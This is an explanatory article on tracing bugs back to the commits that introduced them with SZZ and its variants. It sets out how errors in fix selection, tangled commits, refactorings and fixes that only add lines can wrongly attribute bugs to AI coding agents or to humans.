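# Tracing bugs to the commits that introduced them, and how far the result can be used to blame AI coding agents

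## From a bug fix to a commit and its author

A bug fix shows where the bug was, but not how it got there. Tracing the bug means working backwards from the fix, through the project's history, to the commit (the recorded change) that introduced it. Researchers have done this automatically since 2005, mostly with SZZ, a method named after its inventors, Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller. They use the results to study how mistakes enter software and to test tools that predict which commits are risky. Software maintainers have a more immediate need. They have to know which released versions contain a security flaw, and that depends on finding the commit that introduced it, as *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) points out.

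Since 2025 researchers have also used tracing to determine whether a human or an AI coding agent introduced a bug. Agents are programs that write and change code on their own once a developer has given them a task. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 15 to 20% of GitHub projects used agents in late 2025. In a newer sample, according to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), adoption was more than twice as high. Findings about the bugs that agents introduce inform decisions about which tools to buy, how closely to review agents' work and what rules to set for them. If tracing errors affect agents and humans unequally, those decisions will rest on a difference that does not exist.

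### Commits, diffs and blame

Most open-source projects use a program called Git to keep their history as a series of commits. According to GitHub's help page *Commits*, a commit records changes to one or more files under a unique ID that identifies what changed, when, and who changed it. The author adds a short message and can list co-authors.

A diff shows what a commit changed, with a minus sign before each line the commit removed and a plus sign before each line it added. An edited line has no sign of its own, so if a programmer corrects one character, the diff shows the old line with a minus and the new line with a plus.

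`git blame` prints each line of a file with the commit that last modified it and that commit's author and date. That author may not be to blame for a bug in the line, since they may only have corrected its spelling. According to Git's manual, the output has no information about deleted or replaced lines.

A programmer who can't tell which line is wrong can use `git bisect` instead. According to Git's handbook, the programmer marks one version that worked and one that doesn't, and Git loads the version halfway between them. Testing that version shows which half of the history contains the commit that introduced the fault, and the search continues in that half until only one commit is left. Because bisecting tracks the program's behavior rather than its text, as blame does, it needs a test that exposes the fault. Researchers who study thousands of old bugs seldom have one for each.

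Contributors usually work on a branch, which is a line of commits separate from the main version of a project. They then open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Other people comment on the diff, automated tests run, and somebody with the necessary rights merges the branch. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes an ordinary merge, which keeps every commit from the branch, and a "squash" merge, which combines them into one. Suppose an agent writes four commits and a developer corrects its work in a fifth. After a squash merge, blame on the main branch gives the same commit for every line that came from the pull request, so a researcher can no longer see there which lines the agent wrote and which the developer corrected.

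### The original SZZ algorithm

*When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) studied two large open-source projects, the programming environment Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla. Git was brand new, and both projects kept their history in an older system, CVS. Its `diff` and `annotate` commands did roughly what `git show` and `git blame` do today (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*). The projects kept their bug reports in a separate database, Bugzilla.

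The algorithm begins by linking commits to bug reports. Programmers often write the number of a report in the message of the commit that repairs the bug, so Śliwerski and colleagues searched the messages for numbers. Plenty of numbers have nothing to do with bugs (one message read "Updated copyrights to 2004"), and they therefore gave each possible link two scores. The score for wording ran from 0 to 2. A link earned one point if the number appeared in a form such as "bug 53784", and one if the message contained a word such as "fixed" or "defect", or consisted only of numbers. The score for content ran from 0 to 4, with a point for each of these conditions:

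- Bugzilla had listed the bug as fixed at least once.
- The commit message contained the report's short description.
- The commit's author was the person assigned to the bug.
- The report had one of the changed files attached to it.

A link counted if it had a content score of at least 2, or a content score of 1 and at least one point for wording. Before this filter, the links covered 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla, so about half of these bugs never entered the analysis.

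Next, the algorithm runs blame on the lines that the fix deleted or changed, using the version just before the fix because the old lines no longer exist in the repaired file. Each commit that blame returns becomes a candidate. If a fix only adds lines, the algorithm has nothing to look up, since the new lines have no earlier history.

In the last step, the algorithm discards any candidate commit made after the bug was reported, because it can't have caused what the reporter saw. There are two exceptions. The algorithm keeps a late candidate that is itself a fix, because it may have been an incomplete repair of the same bug. It also keeps one that is a candidate for another bug reported after that commit. If one fix closes several reports, the algorithm uses the date of the latest report.

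Śliwerski and colleagues called the commits that remained "fix-inducing", meaning that a later fix undid them, which is a weaker claim than saying they introduced a bug. They were looking for broad patterns, not culprits. In Eclipse, for example, 12.2% of the file changes made on Fridays induced a later fix, compared with 11.4% over the whole week. Such a comparison can still be valid when many traces are wrong, as long as wrong traces are about equally common on every day. Nobody knew how common they were, because the 2005 paper did not test the method's accuracy (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*).

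### An example that works, and one that fails

Imagine a museum that sells tickets online. On 3 March a programmer, Ana, writes a short Python file that gives visitors aged 60 and over a reduced price. On 10 April the museum raises the limit to 65, and Ben edits the line that checks the age. He should have written "65 or over" but writes "over 65". On 5 May Chloe makes entry free for small children. Blame now gives this:

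```
Ana     3 Mar    1  FULL = 12
Ana     3 Mar    2  SENIOR = 8
Ana     3 Mar    3
Ana     3 Mar    4  def ticket_price(age):
Ana     3 Mar    5      """Price of one ticket in euros."""
Chloe   5 May    6      if age<6:
Chloe   5 May    7          return 0
Ben    10 Apr    8      if age>65:
Ana     3 Mar    9          return SENIOR
Ana     3 Mar   10      return FULL
```

On 20 June a visitor aged 65 complains about paying full price, and the complaint becomes bug report 214. The museum assigns it to Dana, who repairs the fault two days later with a commit that carries the message "Fix bug 214":

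```
-    if age>65:
+    if age>=65:
```

SZZ correctly traces this bug to Ben's commit. The fix's commit message contains both a bug number and the word "fix", the database lists the bug as fixed, and Dana is assigned to it, so the link between the fix and the bug report easily passes SZZ's checks. The fix changed line 8, which blame attributes to Ben's commit in the version before the fix. That commit is older than the report, so SZZ returns it.

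In a variant of this example, a developer asks a coding agent to tidy the file on 2 June, before anyone has complained. The agent puts spaces around the comparison signs, so line 8 becomes `if age > 65:`, but the program behaves as before. When Dana later makes the same repair, blame gives the agent's commit for line 8. The date check doesn't rule that commit out, because 2 June is also earlier than the report. SZZ therefore returns the agent's commit, and a study that relied on it would count the bug as an agent's instead of a human's.

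If the agent had tidied the file on 21 June, after the complaint, the date check would have removed its commit. SZZ would then have returned nothing, because the original algorithm doesn't look for an earlier change to the same line.

With the option `-w`, Git's blame ignores differences in spacing, so here it would lead back to Ben, but not if the agent had also renamed `age` to `visitor_age`. For such cases, the option `--ignore-rev` skips a given commit altogether, but somebody has to know which commits to skip. The 3D graphics project Blender keeps a list of them, reserved for changes such as automatic reformatting and mass spelling corrections. Later variants of SZZ try to filter out harmless edits automatically. Bisecting would have avoided the problem, given a test that checks the price at age 65. The price is 8 euros in Ana's version and 12 in every version from Ben's commit until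 the repair, whether or not an agent tidies the file in between.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers measure a tracing method by comparing the commits it names with the commits that really introduced the bug. For a single fix:

- Precision is the number of correct commits named, divided by the number of all commits named.
- Recall is the number of correct commits named, divided by the number of commits that really introduced the bug.
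- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

SZZ gets a perfect score on the original museum example and zero after the tidying. Its score would fall in between if the agent were not involved and Dana, while repairing line 8, also reworded the description on line 5. Ana wrote that line, so SZZ would return Ana's commit as well as Ben's.

| Version of the example | Commits named | Precision | Recall | F1 |
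|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ben's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent tidies the file before the report | The agent's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No tidying, but Dana also rewords line 5 | Ben's and Ana's | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

Risse and Böhme score a method on many fixes by averaging precision and recall separately over the fixes, then calculating F1 from the two averages. If the three versions were three separate fixes, precision would be 0.5, recall 0.67 and F1 0.57.

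These measures don't show who gets blamed when a trace is wrong, which matters a great deal for agents. If Chloe, rather than the agent, had tidied the file, the second row would still contain three zeros. Two methods with the same F1 could therefore give quite different impressions of agents if one tends to pick reformatting commits and agents do more of the reformatting.

### What an agent is and how its commits look

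Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop to reach a goal and has access to tools. A surrounding program sends the model a description of the task. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, such as reading a file or running the tests, the program carries it out, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and sends back the result. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is complete. By then the agent may have edited many files, and it may commit the changes or open a pull request itself.

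Code completion, the older kind of AI help, suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. It leaves no trace in the history, and Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a repository whether anyone used it. So the "human" commits that a study compares with agent commits may well contain lines that a completion tool wrote and a person accepted.

Agents often leave a mark, such as a bot account or a co-author line. The cloud agent of GitHub's Copilot is among the easiest to recognize. Copilot appears as the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task appears as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) describes other agents that work under the developer's own name with no distinguishing mark.

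### Four inferences behind one sentence

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. The sentence "an agent caused this vulnerability" sounds like a single observation, but it depends on four inferences:

1. This commit is the fix for the vulnerability.
2. That earlier commit introduced the fault.
3. An agent wrote the earlier commit.
4. The agent is responsible for the fault.

A study can be right about one of them and still be wrong about another. In the museum example with the tidying, Dana's commit is the fix, and an agent did write the commit that SZZ returns. Blaming the agent is still wrong, because the fault is Ben's. Better detection of agents would only make a researcher more confident in the mistake. If a study identified the fix, the origin and the author correctly in 80% of cases each, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right in only about half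 of its cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Public counts of vulnerabilities attributed to AI tools, such as the tracker at Georgia Tech, depend on all three being right.

A project's history can't settle who is responsible for a bug. Suppose Ben had told an agent to give the reduced price to visitors "over 65" instead of editing line 8 himself. The agent would have written the same faulty line, exactly as Ben asked, and would be its author. Somebody may also have reviewed the change and merged it. Release notes on GitHub used to list a pull request from Copilot's cloud agent under Copilot alone, but since June 2026 they have also named the developer who asked for it, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). An investigator can sometimes learn more about that agent's changes, because its commits now link to a log of the session in which it wrote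 the code. If an agent's commits have no such link, the repository may not show whose mistake the faulty line was.

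## Choosing the fixes and separating the repair from other edits

A tracing study starts from a list of fix commits. Researchers usually compile it by searching commit messages for words such as "fix", by following links between commits and bug reports or, for vulnerabilities, by looking up the repair in a published security advisory. If a listed commit fixed no bug, even a flawless trace from it ends at a harmless commit. Many commits that do fix a bug also contain other edits, and tracing those edits leads to harmless commits too.

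### Keywords and links to bug reports

Keyword search takes the least effort because it needs only the project's history. However, it picks up the commit message "Fix spelling in the price list", which repairs no bug, and misses "Reduced price applies from 65 again", which does. In *Favia*, a paper on finding the commits that repair known vulnerabilities, Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) call such methods brittle because they depend on developers' vocabulary and habits. Such methods also miss repairs that a project makes without announcing them. The error rate of keyword search alone is hard to estimate because the large manual checks described below tested links to bug reports instead.

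A link to a bug report is better evidence, because it shows that somebody reported a problem. In *Issues with SZZ*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) checked such links in 38 Apache Software Foundation projects, which track bug reports in Jira. In the median project, SZZ's original linking rules found 85% of the correct links and added 12 wrong links for every 100 correct ones.

SZZ did far worse on some projects. In Commons Collections, it found only 19% of the links. Its rules favor links where the commit's author is the person assigned to the report, and developers there had often assigned nobody. In Parquet, SZZ treated GitHub pull request numbers as Jira report numbers and produced more than four wrong links for every correct one. Searching for full Jira identifiers, such as "IVY-1391", instead of bare numbers solved most of these problems. This method found 99.7% of the correct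 links in the median project and added fewer than 2 wrong ones per 100.

### Bug reports that describe no bug

A commit can be correctly linked to a report that isn't about a bug. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects. One author classified them all by fixed rules. A second reclassified the 3,093 that seemed misfiled, without seeing the first's choices, and the two resolved their disagreements together.

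Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, ranging from 24.9% to 40.8% across the projects. They included requests for improvements, new features, clearer documentation and tidier code. One user complained that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting. The setting's name was misspelled in the documentation, which the developers corrected. On average, 39% of the files that a researcher would have marked as defective had never had a bug.

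The share depends partly on what counts as a bug. One report described how the content-management software Jackrabbit could use a great deal of memory when it fetched data from an Oracle database. The developers wrote an algorithm that used less memory. Herzig and colleagues classified the report as a request for improvement because the old code contained no defect, though a user whose server had run out of memory might call it a bug. The share also depends on the tracker's design. According to *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020), the Bugzilla tracker produced more mislabeled reports because "bug" was its default type and users left it unchanged.

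Later checks also found many mislabeled "bug" reports, though the share varies. Herbold and colleagues validated 11,295 "bug" reports with links to commits. In the median project, 42.3% were mislabeled, even though the validators kept the original label when in doubt. Falcão, Barbosa and colleagues read 6,537 reports labeled "bug" or "defect" in eight GitHub projects and rejected 23% (*On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs*, 2020). That lower figure may be the better guide for studies of coding agents, most of which use GitHub. Only 1.3% of the reports that Herbold and colleagues sampled from other categories were really bugs, so a researcher can correct most of the error by checking only the "bug" reports. The checking is still slow, and Herzig and colleagues spent 725 hours on theirs.

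Wrong links and wrong labels together left only about half of SZZ's list of fix commits correct in the median Apache project. For every 100 real fix commits, SZZ found 87 and added 81 that fixed no bug. Herbold and colleagues also ran an improved tracing method twice, once from validated fixes and once from unvalidated ones. For every 100 bug-introducing commits it returned from the validated fixes, it returned about 70 more from the unvalidated ones. A study that skips validation could therefore get around 40% of its "bug-introducing" commits (70 of 170) from changes that fixed no bug. It would partly be measuring whose code people later improved, which might count against agents simply because they write many first versions.

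### Advisories with no fix, or no flaw

Studies of vulnerabilities usually begin with entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list in which each known flaw has its own number. If an entry links to the commit that repaired the flaw, the fix is easy to identify. Often there is no link, and researchers have to search the project's history, which for the Linux kernel means more than 1.4 million commits.

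Storhaug and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a flaw in Pomm, a PHP database tool, that let attackers run their own database commands. The commit that repaired it makes quotation marks and backslashes harmless in one converter. Another commit also deals with backslashes, but in a different converter, and is unrelated to the flaw. The researchers' system, Favia, first ranks all commits with a conventional classifier. A language-model agent then examines each top candidate within the code as it stood just before that commit. Favia reached a recall of up to 0.98. They also show that many earlier tests were too easy. F1 scores rose by as much as 95% when the wrong candidates were random commits instead of the lookalikes that a real search turns up.

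Some entries describe flaws that never existed. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slops*, a July 2026 report by the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) examined 55 advisories from a single GitHub account and judged 54 to be fabricated. Several concerned the database software SQLite, and the US National Vulnerability Database had rated some of these critical. Berger compared six of the SQLite entries with the source code and ran the attacks they described, none of which caused a crash. One entry attributed the flaw to a function that didn't exist in the affected version, and another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a 2,706-line file. A third listed a patch in version 3.51.3 to a file that had not changed since 3.51.2.

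This is strong evidence that the flaws were invented. The evidence that an AI wrote the advisories is weaker, since it rests partly on an AI-text detector. The figure of 54 out of 55 doesn't show how common false entries are in general, because all of these came from one account. According to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026), MITRE, which runs the CVE list, seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog's report appeared. A researcher who downloaded the list earlier that week could still have the rejected entries.

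A study that requires a link to a fix would probably have excluded these entries, since Berger lists a missing commit link among the warning signs. A program that looks for the most plausible fix might have matched them to unrelated commits. Berger also warns that an AI agent asked to repair an invented flaw may write a patch for it. If a project accepted that patch, its history would contain a genuine commit whose message cites a CVE number, even though there was no bug to fix.

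### How much of a fix is the repair

A tangled commit mixes a bug fix with unrelated edits. A programmer who repairs a calculation may also rename a variable and reword a comment in the same commit. This causes no trouble in everyday work, but SZZ runs blame on every line the commit deleted or edited, whatever the reason.

Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, manually classified more than 7,000 commits from five Java projects. They counted a commit as tangled only when they had no doubt, for example when its message mentioned two separate bug reports or extra "formatting and cleanup". Up to 15% of bug fixes were tangled. An extended version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, gives a range of 7% to 20%.

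These figures are uncertain because most commits were too hard to classify. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) report in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* that Herzig and Zeller judged 298 of 3,047 bug fixes to be tangled and 251 not, and left the other 2,498 undecided, so the true share of tangled fixes could be anywhere between 10% and 92%.

Herbold and colleagues labeled individual lines instead of whole commits. Sixty-four researchers and programmers took part, with co-authorship offered to those who labeled at least 200 commits accurately enough. Four people independently labeled each changed line as part of the repair, a test, documentation, spacing, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or an unrelated improvement. A label counted if at least three agreed. The data cover 289,904 lines in 3,498 commits, which fixed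 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Researchers had already validated these bugs by hand, so mislabeled reports could not distort the result.

| Label | All changed lines | Production code only |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation, including comments | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Spacing | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
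| No agreement, at least one vote for repair | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| No agreement, no vote for repair | 6.0% | 3.1% |

Production code is the program itself, without its tests and examples. The table pools the lines of all commits, so large commits dominate it. Herbold and colleagues also calculated the share of repair lines in each commit. The median was 25%, with a confidence interval from 22% to 29%. If all the disputed lines were part of the repair, the upper limit would rise to 38%, so their estimate is 22% to 38%.

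In production code the median was 75%, and the upper limit by the same reasoning is 93%. The paper gives the lower limit as 60% in one place and 69% in another, but its own rule, which takes the bottom of the confidence interval, gives 71%. The median is well above the pooled 49% because many fixes are almost pure repair, while a smaller number contain many other edits.

The overall figure of 22% to 38% makes the problem look worse for tracing than it is, because it includes lines that the fix added, such as new tests, which blame can't trace to an earlier commit.

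### A fix with 40 changed lines

Suppose that a fix edits 40 existing lines, and that 12 of them are the repair. If each of the other 28 lines came from a different commit, blame would return 28 innocent commits. If the commit that introduced the bug had also written those 28 lines, blame would return none. Most fixes fall somewhere in between, like this invented one for the museum's ticket shop:

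| What the fix edits | Lines | Commits that blame returns |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty price calculation | 12 | 1, which introduced the bug |
| Tests | 16 | 3 |
| Comments | 6 | 2 |
| A renamed variable | 3 | 2 |
| Reworded error messages | 3 | 1 |

If these commits are all different and older than the bug report, SZZ returns nine commits, eight of which did not introduce the bug. Recall is 1.0, but precision is 0.11.

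Suppose a coding agent made the five commits behind the tests and comments, and humans made the other four. A study that counts every commit SZZ returns would record five bug-introducing commits for the agent and four for humans, although the only commit that introduced a bug was a human's.

### Ways to isolate the repair

The simplest remedy is to drop test and documentation files, which researchers can usually recognize by their folder or file extension. Georgia Tech's tracker similarly narrows a fix to security-relevant files. In the example, dropping the tests leaves six commits, and also ignoring code comments leaves four. Precision rises to 0.25, and the agent's commits disappear from the result.

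Such rules need checking for each project, because not every project sorts its files neatly. Herbold and colleagues found two test files in the production code folder of Apache Commons Math. Filtering can also leave a bug with no fix to trace. In Apache's networking library, the commit linked to bug NET-270 changed only the change log, which a filter would correctly discard, but the real repair was in the commit before it.

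Filtering out the renamed variable requires a program that recognizes refactoring. These programs make mistakes. Human labelers judged that 21.6% of the lines RefactoringMiner 1.0 marked as refactoring were part of the repair, though newer versions may do better. Herbold and colleagues estimated that between 8% and 47% of bugs would still have misleading edits, either in the fix or in the commits traced from it, after a researcher had filtered out tests, comments, spacing and detectable refactoring. The estimate depends mostly on how they counted the disputed lines.

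Automatic untangling tries to split a commit into separate tasks. Herzig and Zeller's algorithm combines several clues, such as how far apart the changed files are in the project's folders. To test it, they merged clean commits into artificial tangles and measured how many edits the algorithm put back into the right group. Real tangles may be harder to separate, because a programmer often makes the extra edits in the same lines or functions as the repair. Splitting a commit doesn't identify which group is the repair, and for some commits Herzig and Zeller needed a second program to decide. When they compared bug counts before and after untangling, they found that on average at least 16.6% of source files had been wrongly associated with bug reports.

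If a project has good tests, a researcher can instead look for a smaller set of edits that still makes them pass. Herzig and Zeller cite a study by Dallmeier that did this for two projects and found that, on average, only half of the changed statements were needed to fix the bug. Like bisecting, this works only if a test exposes the bug.

A language model can read the bug report and the diff and pick the lines that relate to the complaint. In the museum example, it could exclude the reworded error messages, which no rule about folders or comments would catch. But it could also keep them by mistake because they mention ticket prices. Storhaug and colleagues saw this weakness in the related task of choosing whole commits, where their agent made more than 85% of its errors by relying on superficial resemblances or misunderstanding the cause of the flaw.

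It is difficult to measure precisely how well any of these remedies works, because people also disagree about which lines belong to a repair. In production code, Herbold and colleagues estimated that a single labeler mislabels about 9% of lines by accident. Accidents alone could not explain why the labelers split on 14.3% of lines, so some of the splits were real disagreements about what belonged to the repair.

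### Why keywords may treat agents and humans differently

Keyword search finds a bug only if whoever repaired it used the expected words. This can distort a comparison if agents write "fix" more often than humans do, a habit that studies comparing the two have measured. Suppose that agents and humans introduce 100 bugs each, and that every bug gets repaired. Agents write "fix" in 90% of their repairs and humans in 60% of theirs. Agents repair 70 of the bugs that agents introduced, but only 20 of those that humans introduced, and humans repair the rest. A keyword search then finds:

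- 81 of the agents' bugs (0.9 × 70 + 0.6 × 30)
- 66 of the humans' bugs (0.9 × 20 + 0.6 × 80)

Agents now seem to introduce 23% more bugs than humans, although the true numbers are equal and every trace is correct. If agents had repaired the same share of agent-introduced and human-introduced bugs, the search would have missed the same number from each group, and the comparison would have been fair.

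Agents' working habits could also produce false fixes. An agent might commit a first draft, run the tests and commit "Fix failing test" ten minutes later, where a human would have run the tests before committing. A keyword search would count the second commit as a fix, and tracing it to the first would add a bug to the agent's record that no user ever encountered. If the project squashes its pull requests, the two commits become one on the main branch, so the agent's record would depend on how the project merges its work.

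The problem remains when researchers use bug reports to find fixes. On GitHub, a commit message such as "Fixes #214" closes the report automatically, and Falcão and colleagues treated the commit that closed a report as its fix. If agents include that phrase more reliably than humans, their repairs will again be easier to find. SZZ's original rules could have the opposite effect, because they give the link between a report and a commit a lower score if the report is assigned to Dana but an agent commits the repair from a bot account. A researcher can check which group a selection method favors by taking random samples of agent and human commits, identifying the repairs by hand and comparing how many the method missed in each group.

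## Tracing the repaired lines back: refactoring noise and fixes with nothing to trace

Even a researcher who knows which lines of a fix repair the bug can trace them to the wrong commit, because the last commit to change a line may only have moved it or renamed something in it. Some fixes have no earlier lines to run blame on, and some bugs did not come from any commit. Since 2006, researchers have published SZZ variants that deal with some of these problems.

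### What the main variants change

Bludau and Pretschner (2022), in *PR-SZZ*, and *LLM4SZZ* (2025) describe the best-known variants:

| Variant | Year | Change to the algorithm | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SZZ | 2006 | Ignores comments, blank lines and formatting | Blaming a commit that only tidied the code |
| L-SZZ | 2014 | Keeps only the largest candidate commit | Naming many commits for one bug |
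| R-SZZ | 2014 | Keeps only the most recent candidate commit | Naming many commits for one bug |
| MA-SZZ | 2017 | Ignores merges and changes to file properties, such as permissions | Blaming a commit that changed no code |
| RA-SZZ | 2018 | Ignores refactorings | Blaming a commit that only restructured the code |

AG-SZZ takes its name from the annotation graph, which connects each line to its earlier versions. The algorithm can therefore skip a harmless edit and continue to the one before it. In the museum example where an agent put spaces around the comparison signs, AG-SZZ would skip the agent's commit and return Ben's.

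AG-SZZ still returned some commits that changed no code, such as merges. A person often merges an agent's branch, so stopping the trace at the merge would attribute the agent's bug to that person. MA-SZZ connects the merge to the changes before it so the trace can continue.

L-SZZ keeps only the largest commit from AG-SZZ's list of candidates, and R-SZZ keeps only the newest. If a single commit introduced the bug, precision and recall for that bug are therefore both 1 or both 0. Neither size nor date is strong evidence that a commit introduced the bug, and both may differ between agents and humans. Agents' pull requests tend to be smaller and touch fewer files than humans', according to *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026). In a project that adopted agents last year, the agents' commits are also among the newest. Suppose that a fix edits two lines, one from a 600-line commit that a human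 made in 2023 and one from a 20-line commit that an agent made last month. L-SZZ returns the human's commit and R-SZZ returns the agent's, regardless of which one introduced the bug. V-SZZ, a variant for vulnerabilities, instead traces each line back to its earliest commit.

### How a rename or a move stops the trace

Suppose that museum members get 20% off. On 10 April Ben writes the line that calculates their price, but takes off only 10%. On 2 June an agent renames the function `ticket_price` to `price_for_age`, and has to update every line that uses it. Dana corrects the discount on 22 June. The line has now had three versions:

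```
Ben     10 Apr    return ticket_price(age) * 0.9
Agent    2 Jun    return price_for_age(age) * 0.9
Dana    22 Jun    return price_for_age(age) * 0.8
```

In the version just before Dana's fix, blame attributes the line to the agent, although Ben wrote the wrong number. AG-SZZ can't correct this because the agent changed a name, not just the spacing.

Moving code has the same effect. If the agent had moved Ben's line, unaltered, into a new file, the diff would show a deletion in one file and an addition in the other, and blame would return the agent's commit. Git does follow renames of whole files, but blame searches other files for the same text only if the researcher turns on the `-C` option.

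Neto and colleagues developed RA-SZZ for such cases. According to Bludau and Pretschner, the first version found refactorings with a program called RefDiff, and a later one used RefactoringMiner. RA-SZZ drops refactored lines from the fix before tracing. Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* that if a trace then reaches a refactoring, RA-SZZ continues to the previous version of the line.

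Niu and colleagues found two gaps in this approach. RefDiff recognizes only 13 of more than 90 kinds of refactoring. Both programs also miss lines that had to change because of a refactoring but aren't directly part of it. In the museum example, they would report the line that defines the renamed function but not Ben's line, which uses it. RA-SZZ could therefore still return the agent's commit.

To measure the problem, Niu and colleagues wrote a program, CAT, that also finds these knock-on changes. They applied it to 12,594 supposedly bug-introducing lines from 21 Apache Java projects. These lines came from running ordinary blame on the repair lines that Herbold and colleagues' volunteers had labeled by hand, so unrelated edits in the fixes were not the main source of error. Even so, 1,676 of the lines (13%) were pure refactorings or their knock-on effects. Tracing those lines further back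 removed 145 commits from the list of suspects and added 210 others.

One of the lines was in Apache Ivy, a tool that downloads the libraries a program needs. A developer had moved a faulty line out of the file `BasicURLHandler.java`, and blame attributed the bug to the commit that moved it. Another Ivy commit shows why a tracing program can't skip every line that contains a refactoring. It renamed the variable `iter` to `iterator` and, on the same line, changed its value to a wrong one. CAT therefore skips a line only if it finds no other change in it.

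Two of the researchers checked 180 of CAT's labels by hand and found 95% of them correct. But CAT misses cases where a developer splits one line into two, so the true number of wrongly blamed lines may be somewhat higher than 1,676.

### Refactorings that do introduce bugs

Programmers make mistakes when they refactor code, but RA-SZZ and CAT both treat refactorings as if they never change the program's behavior. Di Penta, Bavota and Zampetti (2020), in *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs*, checked how often a refactoring traced by SZZ had actually caused the bug. They ran their own version of SZZ, which filtered out changes to comments and formatting but not refactorings, on 103 Java projects. They then sampled 384 cases in which SZZ had traced a fix to a commit that refactored some of the same lines. Two people examined each case and settled their 117 initial disagreements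 by discussion.

| What the check found | Cases | Had SZZ returned the right commit? |
|---|---|---|
| The refactoring triggered the fix | 147 | Yes |
| The commit introduced the bug, but in lines it had not refactored | 74 | Yes |
| The bug was older than the refactoring | 68 | No |
| The commit or the fix was too tangled to tell | 95 | Unclear |

Di Penta and colleagues conclude that in 62% of cases (237 of 384) nothing showed that the refactoring was responsible. In 74 of those cases SZZ had still found the right commit, so 62% is not its error rate. The trace was right in 58% of the sample, wrong in 18% and unclear in the rest, so at most 42% of traces were wrong. The 58% may be too high. It includes the 147 cases where the researchers held the refactoring responsible, and in about a fifth of those they found no specific bug in the refactored code. They counted these because the fix deleted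 or heavily reworked what the refactoring had created.

In the 68 cases with an older bug, a developer might have moved statements, one of which already contained a wrong condition, into a new class. In other cases, the restructuring itself broke something. *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Spring Boot, a framework for building Java applications. In October 2015 a developer moved nine lines from the method `run` into a new method, but did not pass along the arguments the user had typed on the command line. Four months later a user reported that Spring Boot no longer loaded a configuration file after an upgrade. A variant that treated this change as a harmless refactoring would skip the commit that introduced the bug.

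In Di Penta and colleagues' sample, ignoring every commit that contains a refactoring would remove 68 wrong answers but also 221 right ones. Ignoring only the refactored lines, as RA-SZZ and CAT do, would lose fewer right answers, because the 74 bugs in other lines could still be traced to the right commit. It could still lose many of the 147 bugs that came from the refactoring. To tell these from the 68 older bugs, somebody has to compare how the code behaved before and after the refactoring, by reading it or running a test.

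### Fixes that give blame nothing to look up

Suppose that the museum's program crashes when a visitor leaves the age field empty. Dana repairs it by adding two lines:

```
+    if age is None:
+        return FULL
```

SZZ has no old line to trace here. The fault was a missing check, and blame can't report who failed to write one.

Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh (2021), in *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, call commits that SZZ can't connect "ghost commits". They counted three kinds in 14 Apache projects:

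| Kind of ghost commit | Range across projects | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that only add lines | 5.66–11.72% of fixes | 7.64% |
| Fixes whose candidates SZZ's filters all remove | 0.35–14.49% of fixes | 5.46% |
| Commits that only delete lines | 1.05–4.60% of all commits | 2.68% |

Adding the first two medians suggests that SZZ returns nothing for roughly one fix in eight. Rezk and colleagues examined 142 of the fixes that only add lines and found that nearly half added a check, such as one for a missing value or an empty list. SZZ will therefore undercount the bugs of whichever group forgets such checks more often, agents or humans.

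A fix that adds a check and also edits something unrelated, such as an error message, can be worse for a study than a ghost commit. Bludau and Pretschner warn that SZZ may label the unrelated code as the cause of the bug.

The filter that removes candidates newer than the bug report also causes ghost commits. Developers often use the same report number for the original repair and for later corrections to it. If the first repair introduced a new fault, that repair is newer than the report, so the filter discards it. Of the fixes that lost all their candidates, Rezk and colleagues attribute 35% to this filter. The original algorithm keeps late candidates that are themselves fixes, which should preserve some of these traces.

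SZZ also misses commits that only delete lines, because they leave no line in the current file that can be traced back to them. If an agent removes an age check because it looks redundant, and the program later crashes without it, SZZ can never return the agent's commit. In a sample of 307 deletion-only commits, about 40% cleaned up code, much of it unused. Most such cleanups are presumably harmless, but a study based on SZZ can't count the harmful ones.

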